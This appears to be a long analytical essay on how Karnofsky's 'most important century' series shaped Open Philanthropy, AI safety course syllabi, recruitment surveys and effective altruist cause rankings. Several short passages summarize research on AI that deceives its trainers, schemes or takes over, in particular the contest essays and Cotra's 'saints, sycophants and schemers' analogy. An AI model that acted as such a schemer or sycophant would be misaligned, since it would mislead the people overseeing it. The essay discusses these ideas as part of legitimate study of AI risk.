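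### The official case after the essays

Karnofsky's phrase did not become the foundation's standard way of explaining itself. The web page for its AI program, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, refers readers to the May 2016 post for why the cause is important. Organizations often forget to update such pages, so this proves little on its own. But the newsletter that Open Philanthropy (2023) sent in May of that year doesn't describe this as the most important century either, though it announces Karnofsky's leave of absence, an essay contest, a list of policy ideas and a new blog on AI by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper.

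The foundation also moved away from the long-term framing. In 2023 it renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Staff explained in the *AMA* that people don't need to be longtermists to work on AI or pandemics. They said the new name, which this part of the foundation had used in its early years, did not signal a sharp break in strategy. The change fits the argument Nanda and Alexander made in 2022, that a danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. An employee in 2023 could accept the official case without having a view on digital people or the settlement of the galaxy.

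The same staff said that Open Philanthropy had no "house view" on when advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in disaster. One team was considering periodic surveys of senior staff to see how much their answers differed. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's remark in 2021 that the thesis was a premise "we believe", and with the foundation's references to "our AI worldview". Most likely, the staff agreed that the danger was large enough to justify the grants but disagreed, perhaps widely, about the probabilities. If so, the essays describe the shared conclusion fairly well, but Karnofsky's percentages can't be taken as the foundation's.

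### Prizes for disagreement

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered money for arguments that might change its staff's views. Essays had to address when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, and the judges considered how much each one changed or clarified their thinking. The idea came partly from a similar competition the Future Fund had started before FTX went bankrupt. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and named six winners, who shared $225,000.

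The winners mostly argued that AI was further away or less dangerous than the foundation thought. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, with an argument from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer or dead in 20 years. If investors believed transformative AI was close, they would therefore save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates at the time showed no sign of this. The argument is evidence against short timelines only to the extent that investors have thought carefully about AI. One reader, who had published a rebuttal earlier, was puzzled that the judges rated the essay so highly.

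Quintin Pope won the other first prize for criticizing an analogy with evolution. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behavior fails to keep up, much as humans outgrew the goals evolution gave them. Pope argued that human abilities grew rapidly because people began passing on what they learned to later generations, and that AI training involves no comparable change. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the two second prizes, worth $37,500 each. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default pretend to share its trainers' goals, arguing that it would probably understand those goals before it had any reason to deceive anyone. Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from how often comparable events had happened in the past.

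Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each received $25,000. Cohen argued that AI systems trained to imitate people probably would not cause human extinction. Bates examined how uncertainty affects estimates of AI risk. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of doing so, but nobody knows which. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Yet the risk is below 1% in half of the eight possible combinations, and most of the average comes from the one in which all three chances are 90%. The average estimate of AI risk may likewise be high even if there is a good chance that the risk is very small. In the example, a funder who goes by expected value should still use the 12.5% figure, but also has a strong reason to fund research into which combination is real.

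The foundation awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and specialists debated the risk of human extinction. It called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

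Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He also said that a different panel might have picked other winners. Some readers on the EA Forum were frustrated that they could not tell which arguments had persuaded the judges. One feared that the work of writing and judging the entries would be wasted, and others asked how the judges' estimates had changed. Another thought the list of skeptical winners looked like a sign that the foundation had become less worried about AI at the worst possible moment. Schukraft replied that staff held a range of opinions and that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views very much overall. He added that the winners were naturally more skeptical than the foundation because the contest had asked for the best challenges.

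That answered the question only in general terms. The next annual review, in March 2024, was an obvious place to say more, but in it Berger did not connect the contest with any change in the foundation's views. He did report greater concern about AI, whereas most of the winning essays argued for less. The contest partly fixed the situation Karnofsky had called unhealthy, because skeptics now had texts to criticize and a reason to do it well. But they still could not see how their criticism affected the grants, a shortcoming in a funder whose views, critics said, many people adopted out of deference.

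### Karnofsky leaves the grantmaking

In the same newsletter that mentioned the contest, the foundation announced that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to work on AI safety full-time. He planned to study possible safety standards that could stop companies that adopted them from releasing dangerous AI systems. He returned as director of AI strategy, and in July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive. By October Karnofsky was working on independent projects, some related to responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. The *AMA* adds that the foundation's AI teams no longer reported to him and that he no longer approved grants.

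Karnofsky's decision to give up control of one of the largest AI safety budgets in the world and do the work himself is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. It was consistent with his view in the essays that the field lacked capable people more than it lacked money. Cotra had made a similar but smaller move when she stopped writing forecasts and started making grants. The timing, though, suggests that the thesis alone did not prompt his decision. He had believed it for years while running a foundation, and he left within months of the release of ChatGPT, when it had become plausible that companies and governments would discuss safety standards. Giving up the grants also reduced the conflict of interest created by his family tie to Anthropic.

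The foundation's commitment to AI did not depend on his staying. That autumn it advertised more than 20 new positions on catastrophic risks and warned applicants not to expect to work closely with him.

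## How the essays reached readers and drew people into AI safety

Karnofsky believed that AI safety was shorter of capable people than of money, so the essays probably had most of their effect, if any, through the jobs their readers took. The essays were easy to find, and several courses assigned them. But in the only survey that measured the essays' influence on careers, very few people in the field counted them among the main reasons for their own.

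### Blog, audio and podcasts

Karnofsky wrote in the roadmap to the series that the thesis got too little attention, "particularly from people whose goal is to make the world better". He offered the series on Cold Takes as blog posts, a podcast, a printable PDF, a free e-book and a Kindle edition for $0.99, the lowest price the store allowed. He also combined the recordings into a single episode, *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*.

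While the series was still coming out, a moderator of LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, reposted the essays there with Karnofsky's permission, one every four days. The moderator thought the series might be the most compelling case anyone had written that we live in an exceptionally important time. *The Most Important Century* (Karnofsky, 2021) introduced the series on 3 September on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their work. 80,000 Hours released its long interview with Karnofsky and presented the thesis in its own article, *This could be the most important century*.

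These channels mostly reached people who already followed effective altruism or AI risk. Ezra Klein, whose New York Times podcast had a much broader audience, interviewed Karnofsky on 5 October 2021, less than two weeks after the closing summary appeared. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein introduced him as the person who best represented the "dual and sometimes warring impulses" of effective altruism, which funds both charities tested in randomized trials and work on much more speculative threats. Many listeners therefore probably heard about the thesis and the movement at the same time. Karnofsky later discussed the essays on the Dwarkesh Podcast, for much of the first part of the conversation.

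Cold Takes lists the formats of the series without reader or download numbers, so it is hard to say how many people started or finished it. The forums show karma, a score based on readers' votes. The introduction had 21 points on the EA Forum, and an announcement of a group discussion of the series, which *Long term future* lists for 21 October 2021, had 13 points and no comments. Individual essays scored higher. *Intro to AI risk*, a reading list that Lizka (2022) compiled for the forum, shows 90 points for Karnofsky's essay on AI timelines and 157 for Ajeya Cotra's guest post for the series. A much longer and more technical post by Cotra from 2022, about how AI might take over, has 218. The scores suggest that forum users liked the essays but didn't treat them as a major event. Karma is a poor measure of readership, though, because people who read the essays on the blog or listened to them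 had no reason to vote.

### Essays as homework

Someone who had never heard of Cold Takes could still come across one of the essays in a course. The most important course was probably AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week online introduction to AI safety run by the student-focused group EA Cambridge. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) Each week, participants read for a couple of hours, then discussed the readings in groups of four to six with a facilitator.

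EA Cambridge's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, which advertised the round starting in January 2022, listed Karnofsky's essay on biological anchors as one of four core readings for week 1. At 30 minutes, it was the longest of the four, but it made up only about 4% of the course's roughly twelve hours of core reading. The previous round had about 150 participants. If the new one was similar in size, the course assigned the essay to about 150 people who had applied to learn about AI safety.

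Richard Ngo, the researcher who compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, kept the essay as core reading later in 2022 and explained PASTA in a note. He also asked groups not to spend too long discussing the timelines reading, because most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

Other organizers chose different essays. Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a course from early 2022 that opened with the essay about settling the galaxy and 100 minutes of reading from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The student group Columbia University Effective Altruism required the biological anchors essay in an AI safety reading group and offered a summary of the whole series as optional reading.

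The EA Handbook, the Centre for Effective Altruism's reading program, included the essays only as optional reading under "More to Explore." The Centre expects participants to read the core posts, which take one to two hours a week. *More to explore on 'What could the future hold? And why care?'* (EA Handbook, 2022) lists the galaxy essay among many readings for and against longtermism. *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (EA Handbook, 2022) lists the timelines essay and Cotra's guest post.

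| Course | Reading from the series | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2021 and 2022 | "Biological anchors" essay | Core, week 1 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | Cotra's guest post | Optional |
| Existential Risks Introductory Course, early 2022 | Galaxy essay | Core, week 1 |
| Columbia AI safety reading group | "Biological anchors" essay | Required, week 1 |
| Columbia AI safety reading group | Series summary, timelines essay | Optional |
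| EA Handbook, July 2022 | Galaxy essay, timelines essay, Cotra's guest post | Optional |

None of these courses required the whole series, only one or two pieces of its argument. In the AI safety courses, the required piece was the forecast. That essay mostly summarizes Cotra's report, and Ngo's curriculum introduces it that way. Without it, an organizer could have assigned another summary of the same research or another article about forecasts. A later version of the handbook's chapter *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* uses an Our World in Data article to cover what experts expect. Karnofsky probably made the material easier to teach, but the courses would have covered AI timelines without him.

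The choice of essay also affected which message readers took away. Karnofsky later worried about people who accept that AI will be powerful but ignore the danger, and reading only a forecast could easily have that effect. The courses covered the danger mainly through other authors, such as Bostrom and Carlsmith. The only piece from the series they used for this purpose was Cotra's post, the series' most vivid piece.

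Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, without references or a trusted adviser. The applicants include "saints" who want to help, "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and "schemers" who want the company for their own purposes. All three can pass any test an eight-year-old is likely to invent. Cotra compares the child to people training a very capable AI system, who can reward good behavior but cannot see which motive produced it.

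Karnofsky's writing stayed on reading lists after 2022. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists Karnofsky's advice to AI companies, from the sequel series, among the course readings. MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, starts its strategy reading list with the essay that defines PASTA. MATS wrote the list for people who had already taken an introductory course, so it was using the essay to train people who had chosen the field rather than to recruit them.

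### What people credited before the essays

A syllabus lists assigned reading but doesn't show whether it changed anyone's plans. Open Philanthropy ran a detailed survey between September and November 2020 to learn what had drawn people into the work. Karnofsky had not yet published the essays, so the answers are a useful baseline for how much writing of any kind tends to influence careers.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey and 217 responded, an unusually high rate given that it took most of them around three hours. The foundation paid each respondent $200 or gave the money to a charity they chose. Its staff and advisers had picked people who worked on longtermist priorities such as AI risk and pandemics, or were interested in doing so, and whose careers looked especially promising. They also gave each person a weight for how much good their career might do, and used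 the weights in many of the results.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, program associate Eli Rose found that when respondents divided credit among 34 organizations, written works, groups and discussion sites, organizations got 60–70%, writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. When a different question also let people credit conversations with particular individuals, organizations got roughly 40%, individuals 30%, writing 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%.

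Writing can evidently bring people into the field. In a survey, the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer scored about as well as the most influential organizations under several scoring methods. The differences in impact were much smaller than the gap of over 100 times that the survey's organizers had thought plausible between a few efforts and the rest. Several influences usually contributed to a person's path into AI safety.

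Rose acknowledged a large gap in this baseline. The survey covers people who ended up in or near the work, so it reveals little about anyone who read the same books and was put off. It also mostly reflects influences from 2015 to 2018. Even so, it shows that effective altruism was drawing people into AI safety well before Karnofsky wrote the essays, and that respondents mostly credited organizations and personal contact.

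### Five out of 329

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which funds the programs, groups and writing that bring people into a field, ran a similar survey in 2023. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at AI safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their career paths. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a member of the team, reported that five respondents named Cold Takes.

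| Influence named in the top four | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Cold Takes | 5 | 1.5% |

Five people out of 329 is 1.5%. With so few mentions, chance could have moved the result a good deal in either direction. If the respondents had been a random sample from a much larger field, a 95% interval for the true share p would include every value that satisfies

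|5/329 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/329)

The true shares that would make a result of 1.5% unsurprising range from about 0.7% to 3.5%, or between 2 and 12 people in a group of this size. The upper end would put Cold Takes level with Bostrom's writing, and the gap between the two could easily be luck. If nobody named both, and each mention was equally likely to go to either, a split at least as uneven as the observed 5 to 12 would come up about one time in seven. The same calculation for MacAskill's 17 mentions gives about one in sixty. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Cold Takes and Yudkowsky, or the far larger one between Cold Takes and university groups.

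The interval covers only sampling error, which is probably the smaller problem. Bergal's team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organizations, so people who entered the field through those organizations are likely to be overrepresented. The respondents also knew who was asking and may have more readily thought of things Open Philanthropy had funded. Both problems should inflate the figures for university groups and 80,000 Hours relative to those for a blog, so it is safer to compare Cold Takes with other people's writing.

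Cold Takes received 5 of the 106 mentions of the seven writers in the table, or just under 5%. In the 2020 survey, writing received 15–30% of all credit, depending on the question. If that was still true in 2023, Cold Takes would get about 5% of that share, or roughly 1% of the credit for people's careers. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys with different respondents and assumes that each mention represents equal credit. But it is close to the figure from the simple count.

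Bergal's summary lists Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord, Scott Alexander, the video maker Rob Miles, the journalist Kelsey Piper and 80,000 Hours as examples of writing and video that had influenced careers. The list does not include Karnofsky, although Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in the year he published the essays and must have known about them. Bergal adds that a few successful works have most of the influence, and that most people who produce such material should not expect to reach many readers.

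The essays may still have been worth writing even if they influenced only a few people. Rose wrote of the 2020 survey that something "just 5 survey respondents" found meaningful was worth knowing about, because each of them might do a lot of good. Bergal makes a related argument about recruitment, that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem has roughly doubled their own contribution. If the essays were decisive for only two or three people, those careers would add up to far more working time than Karnofsky spent writing. The extra work would not necessarily be useful. Bergal believes capacity building has done much more good than harm, but acknowledges that it can misrepresent ideas to a broad audience or give influence to people who make the field worse.

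### Why the count could be too low or too high

The survey's timing put the essays at a heavy disadvantage. Bergal says that the answers mainly capture influences from 2020 to 2022. The essays existed for only about half of that period, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about AI for many years. Open Philanthropy also estimated in 2020 that people usually took two to four years from first hearing about effective altruism to become involved enough for its advisers to recommend them. Someone who discovered the movement through Karnofsky in September 2021 might well not have come to the foundation's attention until 2024 or 2025.

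Many respondents had presumably chosen their careers before the essays appeared. A commenter on the 2020 survey noted that in a broader survey of effective altruists that year, only about a quarter of the most engaged members had joined after 2017. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents, or about 82 people, were still choosing a path when the essays came out, five is 6% of that group, four times the headline figure. The one-quarter share is a guess, and the 2023 survey deliberately included people early in their careers, so the right correction may be smaller.

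The question also doesn't capture indirect influence. A person who heard Karnofsky on the 80,000 Hours podcast might name 80,000 Hours, and if only five of the 66 people who named it had that interview in mind, the true count for the essays would be ten. Others may have heard the argument from a university group organizer who had read the series, and credited the group. The online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals got five mentions, the same number as Cold Takes, and a core reading in its first week came from that blog. The count also excludes anyone who would have ranked the essays fifth.

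There are also reasons to think five is too many. A respondent who wrote "Cold Takes" could have meant something on the blog other than the essays. It also highlights *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, a short series unrelated to AI risk, and by 2023 it had the sequel series, which gave practical career advice. Karnofsky had helped run the foundation that conducted the survey, and some respondents may have hoped for its money. Finally, people who name an influence are not saying that they would have chosen another career without it.

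The count seems more likely to be too low than too high, mainly because of the timing. But even multiplying it by four would give only 20 people, slightly more than for MacAskill's writing and about half as many as for Yudkowsky's. Some of the same corrections would also raise the totals for other recent influences. The count would have to be off by much more for the essays to have been one of the main routes into AI safety by 2023.

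### People who describe the route themselves

The clearest account of the essays leading someone to a career in AI safety comes from a reader who reviewed the series beneath the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's roadmap. The reader heard about the essays on Ezra Klein's podcast, before reading LessWrong, and thought at the time that advanced AI was a long way off and would probably matter only moderately. The essays were among the first things the reader found on AI risk, and they "basically swayed" the reader toward expecting transformative AI within a few decades. The reader then decided to become an alignment researcher, partly because of the series.

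This is good evidence that the essays could change both the beliefs and the career of someone outside the movement's usual circles. The podcast also mattered, because the reviewer might never have found the blog without Klein. Given the size of Klein's audience, the reviewer guessed that plenty of others had a similar experience, but one review is not enough to establish that. Readers who were unmoved by the essays, or who had already been working on AI safety for years, had much less reason to write about how the series affected them.

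The reviewer's account also can't establish what would have happened without the essays. A person ready to change careers after reading a series of blog posts might have been persuaded a year or two later by something else, perhaps ChatGPT. In that case, the essays added a year or two of research, plus whatever the reader achieved by arriving early. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, described a similar effect to Bergal. Friends in Oxford who already thought about AI safety may have brought Brewer's interest forward by about six months, a rough estimate of a kind that few people attempt.

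Bergal collected accounts from nine people with seemingly high-impact jobs in AI safety, most of whom had entered the field within the previous five years. None of them mentioned the essays. This is limited evidence that the essays had little influence. Even if they had been important to one in five people in the field, there would be about a 13% chance that a random group of nine included none of those people. Bergal also chose the nine to illustrate the effects of capacity building and did not try to make them representative.

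The nine stories are more useful for showing how writing influences a career when it does. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, was handed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later took part in MATS, and says Apollo would not exist without it. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard and joined a group that met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He thinks the people who kept encouraging him to apply for things made a big difference. In both cases a book came early, and other people and programs turned the interest into a job.

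Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard. If it followed the standard curriculum of 2021 or 2022, his first week included Karnofsky's essay on biological anchors. He remembered that the other members were "extremely cool" and seriously planned to work on AI safety. He also thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat. Someone like Kaufman could have found an essay persuasive and still reasonably left it off a list of four influences.

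Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, credited *The Precipice* with convincing him that AI was the most pressing existential risk. In 2022 he flew from Australia to a workshop in Berkeley, where he met Karnofsky and Cotra, and he ranked the workshop third among his influences, just after the book. Max Nadeau got to know Cotra during an internship, and she later offered him a job. Karnofsky and Cotra therefore helped some people into the field in person, and they probably would have done so even if Karnofsky had not written the essays.

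Neel Nanda did not mention the essays when he told Bergal how he came to work on AI safety, although he had named them as a partial inspiration for his 2022 post arguing that AI risk is urgent even without longtermism. He instead mentioned a Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky that he read at 14, a summer program, the Cambridge effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. That path began years before the essays existed. The essays gave him a better way to explain AI safety to others once he was already in the field, and anyone who joined because of his post would have had little reason to name Karnofsky.

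Some course facilitators passed the material on in the same way. Mitchell Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes taking AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and returning as a paid facilitator in 2022 and 2023. Reynolds condensed about 30 hours of readings and discussions into notes that take half an hour to read, and quoted Cold Takes on the need to help people understand the core challenges. Readers of those notes could absorb some of Karnofsky's thinking without visiting his blog. This indirect influence could exceed the direct effect on careers, but nobody has measured it.

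These accounts also help show what the recruits gave up. Most of the nine were students when they became interested in AI safety, and Nanda had nearly taken a job in finance. Only Kidd describes moving between causes, from climate activism to modeling nuclear winter and then to AI. A commenter on Bergal's post was worried because they had met dozens of people with experience in public health and other worthy causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills. Someone else replied that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and policy specialists, and said they knew two doctors from public health who were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Still, the field could generally grow quickly by recruiting students, without drawing many people away from jobs in global health.

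## What surveys show about cause rankings

People can change their minds about which problem is most important without changing jobs, so the essays may have influenced many effective altruists who would not name them in a career survey. The best evidence is the EA Survey, which has asked members to rate causes since 2015. Members rated AI risk well below global poverty in 2018, but rated the two equally by 2024. However, they had been moving toward AI for years before Karnofsky published the essays, and there is no clear sign that they moved faster afterward.

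### How the survey works

Anyone who identifies with effective altruism can take the survey, and the organizers find respondents mostly through the movement's own channels. In 2017 these included 80,000 Hours, Scott Alexander's blog and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism donated a $1,000 prize for the 2022 wave, according to *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022). The results describe people who heard about the survey and chose to finish it. If a blog with many readers who worry about AI promoted the survey more in one year, AI's score could rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

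Respondents score each cause from 1 to 5, where the scores mean that it should get no resources (1), some resources (2) or significant resources (3), or that it is a near-top priority (4) or the top priority (5). They can give several causes the same score. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 16.5% of those who named a top priority named more than one.

The wording of the question can change which cause ranks first. In 2019, global poverty was the most popular single cause, with 62% of respondents calling it a top or near-top priority. When the same people had to pick one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose any other. The rating question listed AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks separately, which divided support for work on existential risk as a whole. The long-term future, which Karnofsky's thesis supports prioritizing, was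 therefore already the most popular broad area two years before the essays.

### AI risk catches up with global poverty

| Wave | Global poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First; 65% call it a top or near-top priority | Behind; between 31% and 48% do |
| 2019 | First; 62% | Third; between 44% and 49% |
| 2020 | First, clearly ahead | Level with research on cause prioritization in second place |
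| 2022 | About level with AI risk | About level with global poverty |
| 2024 | Level with AI risk; about 70% | Level with global poverty; about 70% |

The ranges for AI are bounds that the survey team gave for a group of causes, but they are narrow enough to show a large change. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of respondents who called AI a top or near-top priority rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, or four to five points a year. On the five-point scale, AI and poverty both averaged between 3 and 4 in 2018, when the median rating was 3 for AI and 4 for poverty. In 2024, both averaged just below 4.

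About as many respondents put global poverty at or near the top in 2024 as in 2018, although Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020* shows that its average rating was higher in the earliest waves. AI caught up mainly because more people came to rate it highly too.

The 2022 wave had about 3,000 respondents, who as a group rated poverty, AI and biosecurity almost equally. The survey team compared the causes in pairs, counting 1 for each person who rated the first cause higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for each who rated it lower. The average was close to 0.5 for each pair among the three. AI had a small lead in 2024, when 35% of about 1,850 respondents called it the top priority and 30% chose global health and poverty.

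Ratings cost respondents nothing, because they can score every cause highly. A supplementary survey of about 600 people, conducted in December 2023 and January 2024, asked them to divide a fixed pot of resources:

| Cause | Average share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
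| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

A year after the release of ChatGPT, members who had to choose still gave global health more than AI, though AI and the other existential risks together got 39%. The 2024 survey used broader categories. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports averages of 36.6% for causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% for longtermist causes and 24.3% for animals. The categories differ too much to measure a change between the surveys, but neither survey suggests that members wanted to move most of the money to AI.

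### Committed members and the rest

Priorities differ between people who are deeply involved in effective altruism and people who are not, a difference that these averages don't show. In the 2022 survey, 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, such as AI or biosecurity, and 21% gave it only to near-term human causes, such as global poverty. Among the highly engaged, a group that includes many people who attend conferences, run local groups or work for the movement's organizations, the figures were 47% and 13%. Among the less engaged, they were 26% and 31%. The highly engaged also gave AI the highest average rating of any cause.

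Effective altruists who don't favor AI may leave the movement, so the surveys don't establish that people favor AI more as they learn more. A commenter on the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest in effective altruism partly because of its growing focus on longtermism. Moss replied that this was quite possible, since differing cause preferences had been the second most common reason people gave in 2019 for losing interest.

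The definition of engagement could also explain part of the gap. Someone who has an ordinary job and gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may count as less engaged than someone employed by an AI safety group. Moss answered that people in the sample who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income also leaned more toward longtermist causes than those who had not. The definition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

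*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a smaller survey from 2024 with different results. It covers about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an effective altruist cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and about 35% disagreed that the movement's shift toward longtermism had been positive, against 30% who agreed. Moss objected that AI and biosecurity had ranked highest among more than 500 EA Survey respondents who worked for the movement's organizations. The two surveys also asked different questions, and a person can find a small field promising without thinking it should get the most money. The EA Survey is the better guide to rankings, since it is larger and asks about priority directly. The smaller survey is still good evidence that many active members had reservations about the shift.

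### Agreement with ideas in the essays

No survey wave included a question about whether this is the most important century. The closest questions, added in 2022, are about beliefs that support the thesis or make it matter more.

| Statement, 2022 | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact projects | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good | 46% | 37% |
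| Roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes having no impact more likely | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |

The last statement is closest to Karnofsky's argument about digital people. More than a year after the series ended, only about a quarter of respondents agreed with it. If the essays persuaded many members to worry about AI, they did not persuade most of them of this part of the argument.

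People who agree with one of the four statements tend to agree with the others and to favor longtermist causes. The correlation between a person's average agreement and their preference for longtermist over near-term causes is 0.55, so these beliefs account for about 30% of the variation in that preference. Agreement is more strongly linked to prioritizing AI than to prioritizing biosecurity or nuclear security. Members who rank AI first therefore tend to think somewhat like Karnofsky, but they could have gotten these views from Bostrom or MacAskill.

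Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with the statement about digital minds rose by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and agreement with longtermism fell by about as much. Both changes are tiny, but AI gained support while longtermism did not, which fits Nanda and Alexander's case for AI without longtermism. The drop in agreement with longtermism between 2020 and 2022 was probably much smaller than it looks. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a statement of longtermism, but the 2022 survey used a new list of statements, so the difference may come entirely from the wording.

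### Was there a bend after 2021?

If the essays changed how members ranked causes, AI's rating should have climbed faster after 2021, especially among engaged members, who were more likely to read Cold Takes. The survey team called AI's rise between 2019 and 2022 steady, and Ballan uses the same word for the whole period since the survey first included AI.

The strongest evidence that the rise began early comes from people who took the survey twice. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who answered in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 moved AI into their top or near-top priorities and 7 moved it out. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 times. The net gain of 29 people is 16 percentage points, or eight points a year, faster than the four to five points a year between 2019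 and 2024.

The two rates aren't fully comparable. The 184 people had all stayed in touch with effective altruism for at least two years, whereas each new survey wave includes newcomers, who in 2017 were less keen on AI than veterans. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the later rise needs a special explanation.

In Hurford and Barnett's figures, 17 people dropped global poverty from their top or near-top priorities and 9 added it, a difference that could easily be chance. But 35 people stopped calling it the top priority and only 11 started to. Most of the people who ranked poverty lower seem to have moved it from top to near-top priority.

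By 2019, 42% of survey respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and a small majority had moved to the long-term future. A commenter in a 2022 discussion had joined because of evidence-based giving and then stayed away for a few years. The commenter wrote that at an online conference in 2020, even people whose profiles mentioned global health said they were "now switching to AI".

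A steady climb cannot rule out a modest effect, however, because the survey is a blunt instrument for this purpose. There was no wave in 2021, so the test depends on three points:

bend = (share in 2022 − share in 2020) / 2 − (share in 2020 − share in 2019)

The first term is AI's yearly gain across the period that includes the essays, and the second is its yearly gain just before. With about 2,000 respondents in each wave and a share near 50%, random error alone gives the bend a standard error of about two points a year, so a bend smaller than about four points would be hard to tell from chance. Over two years that comes to eight points, which means the essays would have had to persuade about one respondent in twelve to rank AI higher for the survey to show the effect clearly. The survey could not reliably detect an effect half that size, though it would still be impressive for a series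 of blog posts.

Ratings of AI as a cause rose between 2020 and 2022 among both more and less engaged respondents. The essays probably reached few of the less engaged, so much of the rise among them must have come from something with a wider audience. Ratings among the more engaged could still have risen further, partly because of the essays.

The survey team has published conflicting accounts of how other causes fared. After the 2022 wave, it reported that biosecurity and nuclear security had risen sharply since 2020 and that several other causes had also gained. After the 2024 wave, it reported that most causes had peaked in 2020 and that nuclear security had fallen since then. It attributed the 2020 peak partly to the war in Ukraine, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, which suggests that the earlier account is more accurate. If it is, AI rose between 2020 and 2022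 along with other existential risks. An essay series about AI should have lifted AI more than nuclear security, so this pattern looks more like growing interest in existential risk generally. AI's gains clearly stood out only after 2022, when biosecurity fell and animal welfare was the only other cause to gain.

### Leaders and organizations were ahead

Leaders gave AI and other existential risks high priority well before the essays. In 2019 the Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. The supplementary survey of 2023–24 came after the essays, MacAskill's book and ChatGPT, but ordinary members still wanted a smaller share for AI and other existential risks than those leaders had wanted in 2019, and a larger share for global health and farmed animals.

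The leaders' answers partly depend on who was invited. A commenter on the 2022 results said that people who promoted global health had historically not been invited, and critics of the 2019 exercise doubted that the sample was representative. Such surveys are also very small. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents from a later meeting of this kind, so each person's answer counted for 4% of the result.

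80,000 Hours had already put AI risk and biosecurity first on its 2019 page on urgent global problems, as Rethink Priorities noted at the time, so the essays could hardly have moved AI up its list. When it promoted Karnofsky's thesis in 2021, it was adding an argument for its existing ranking.

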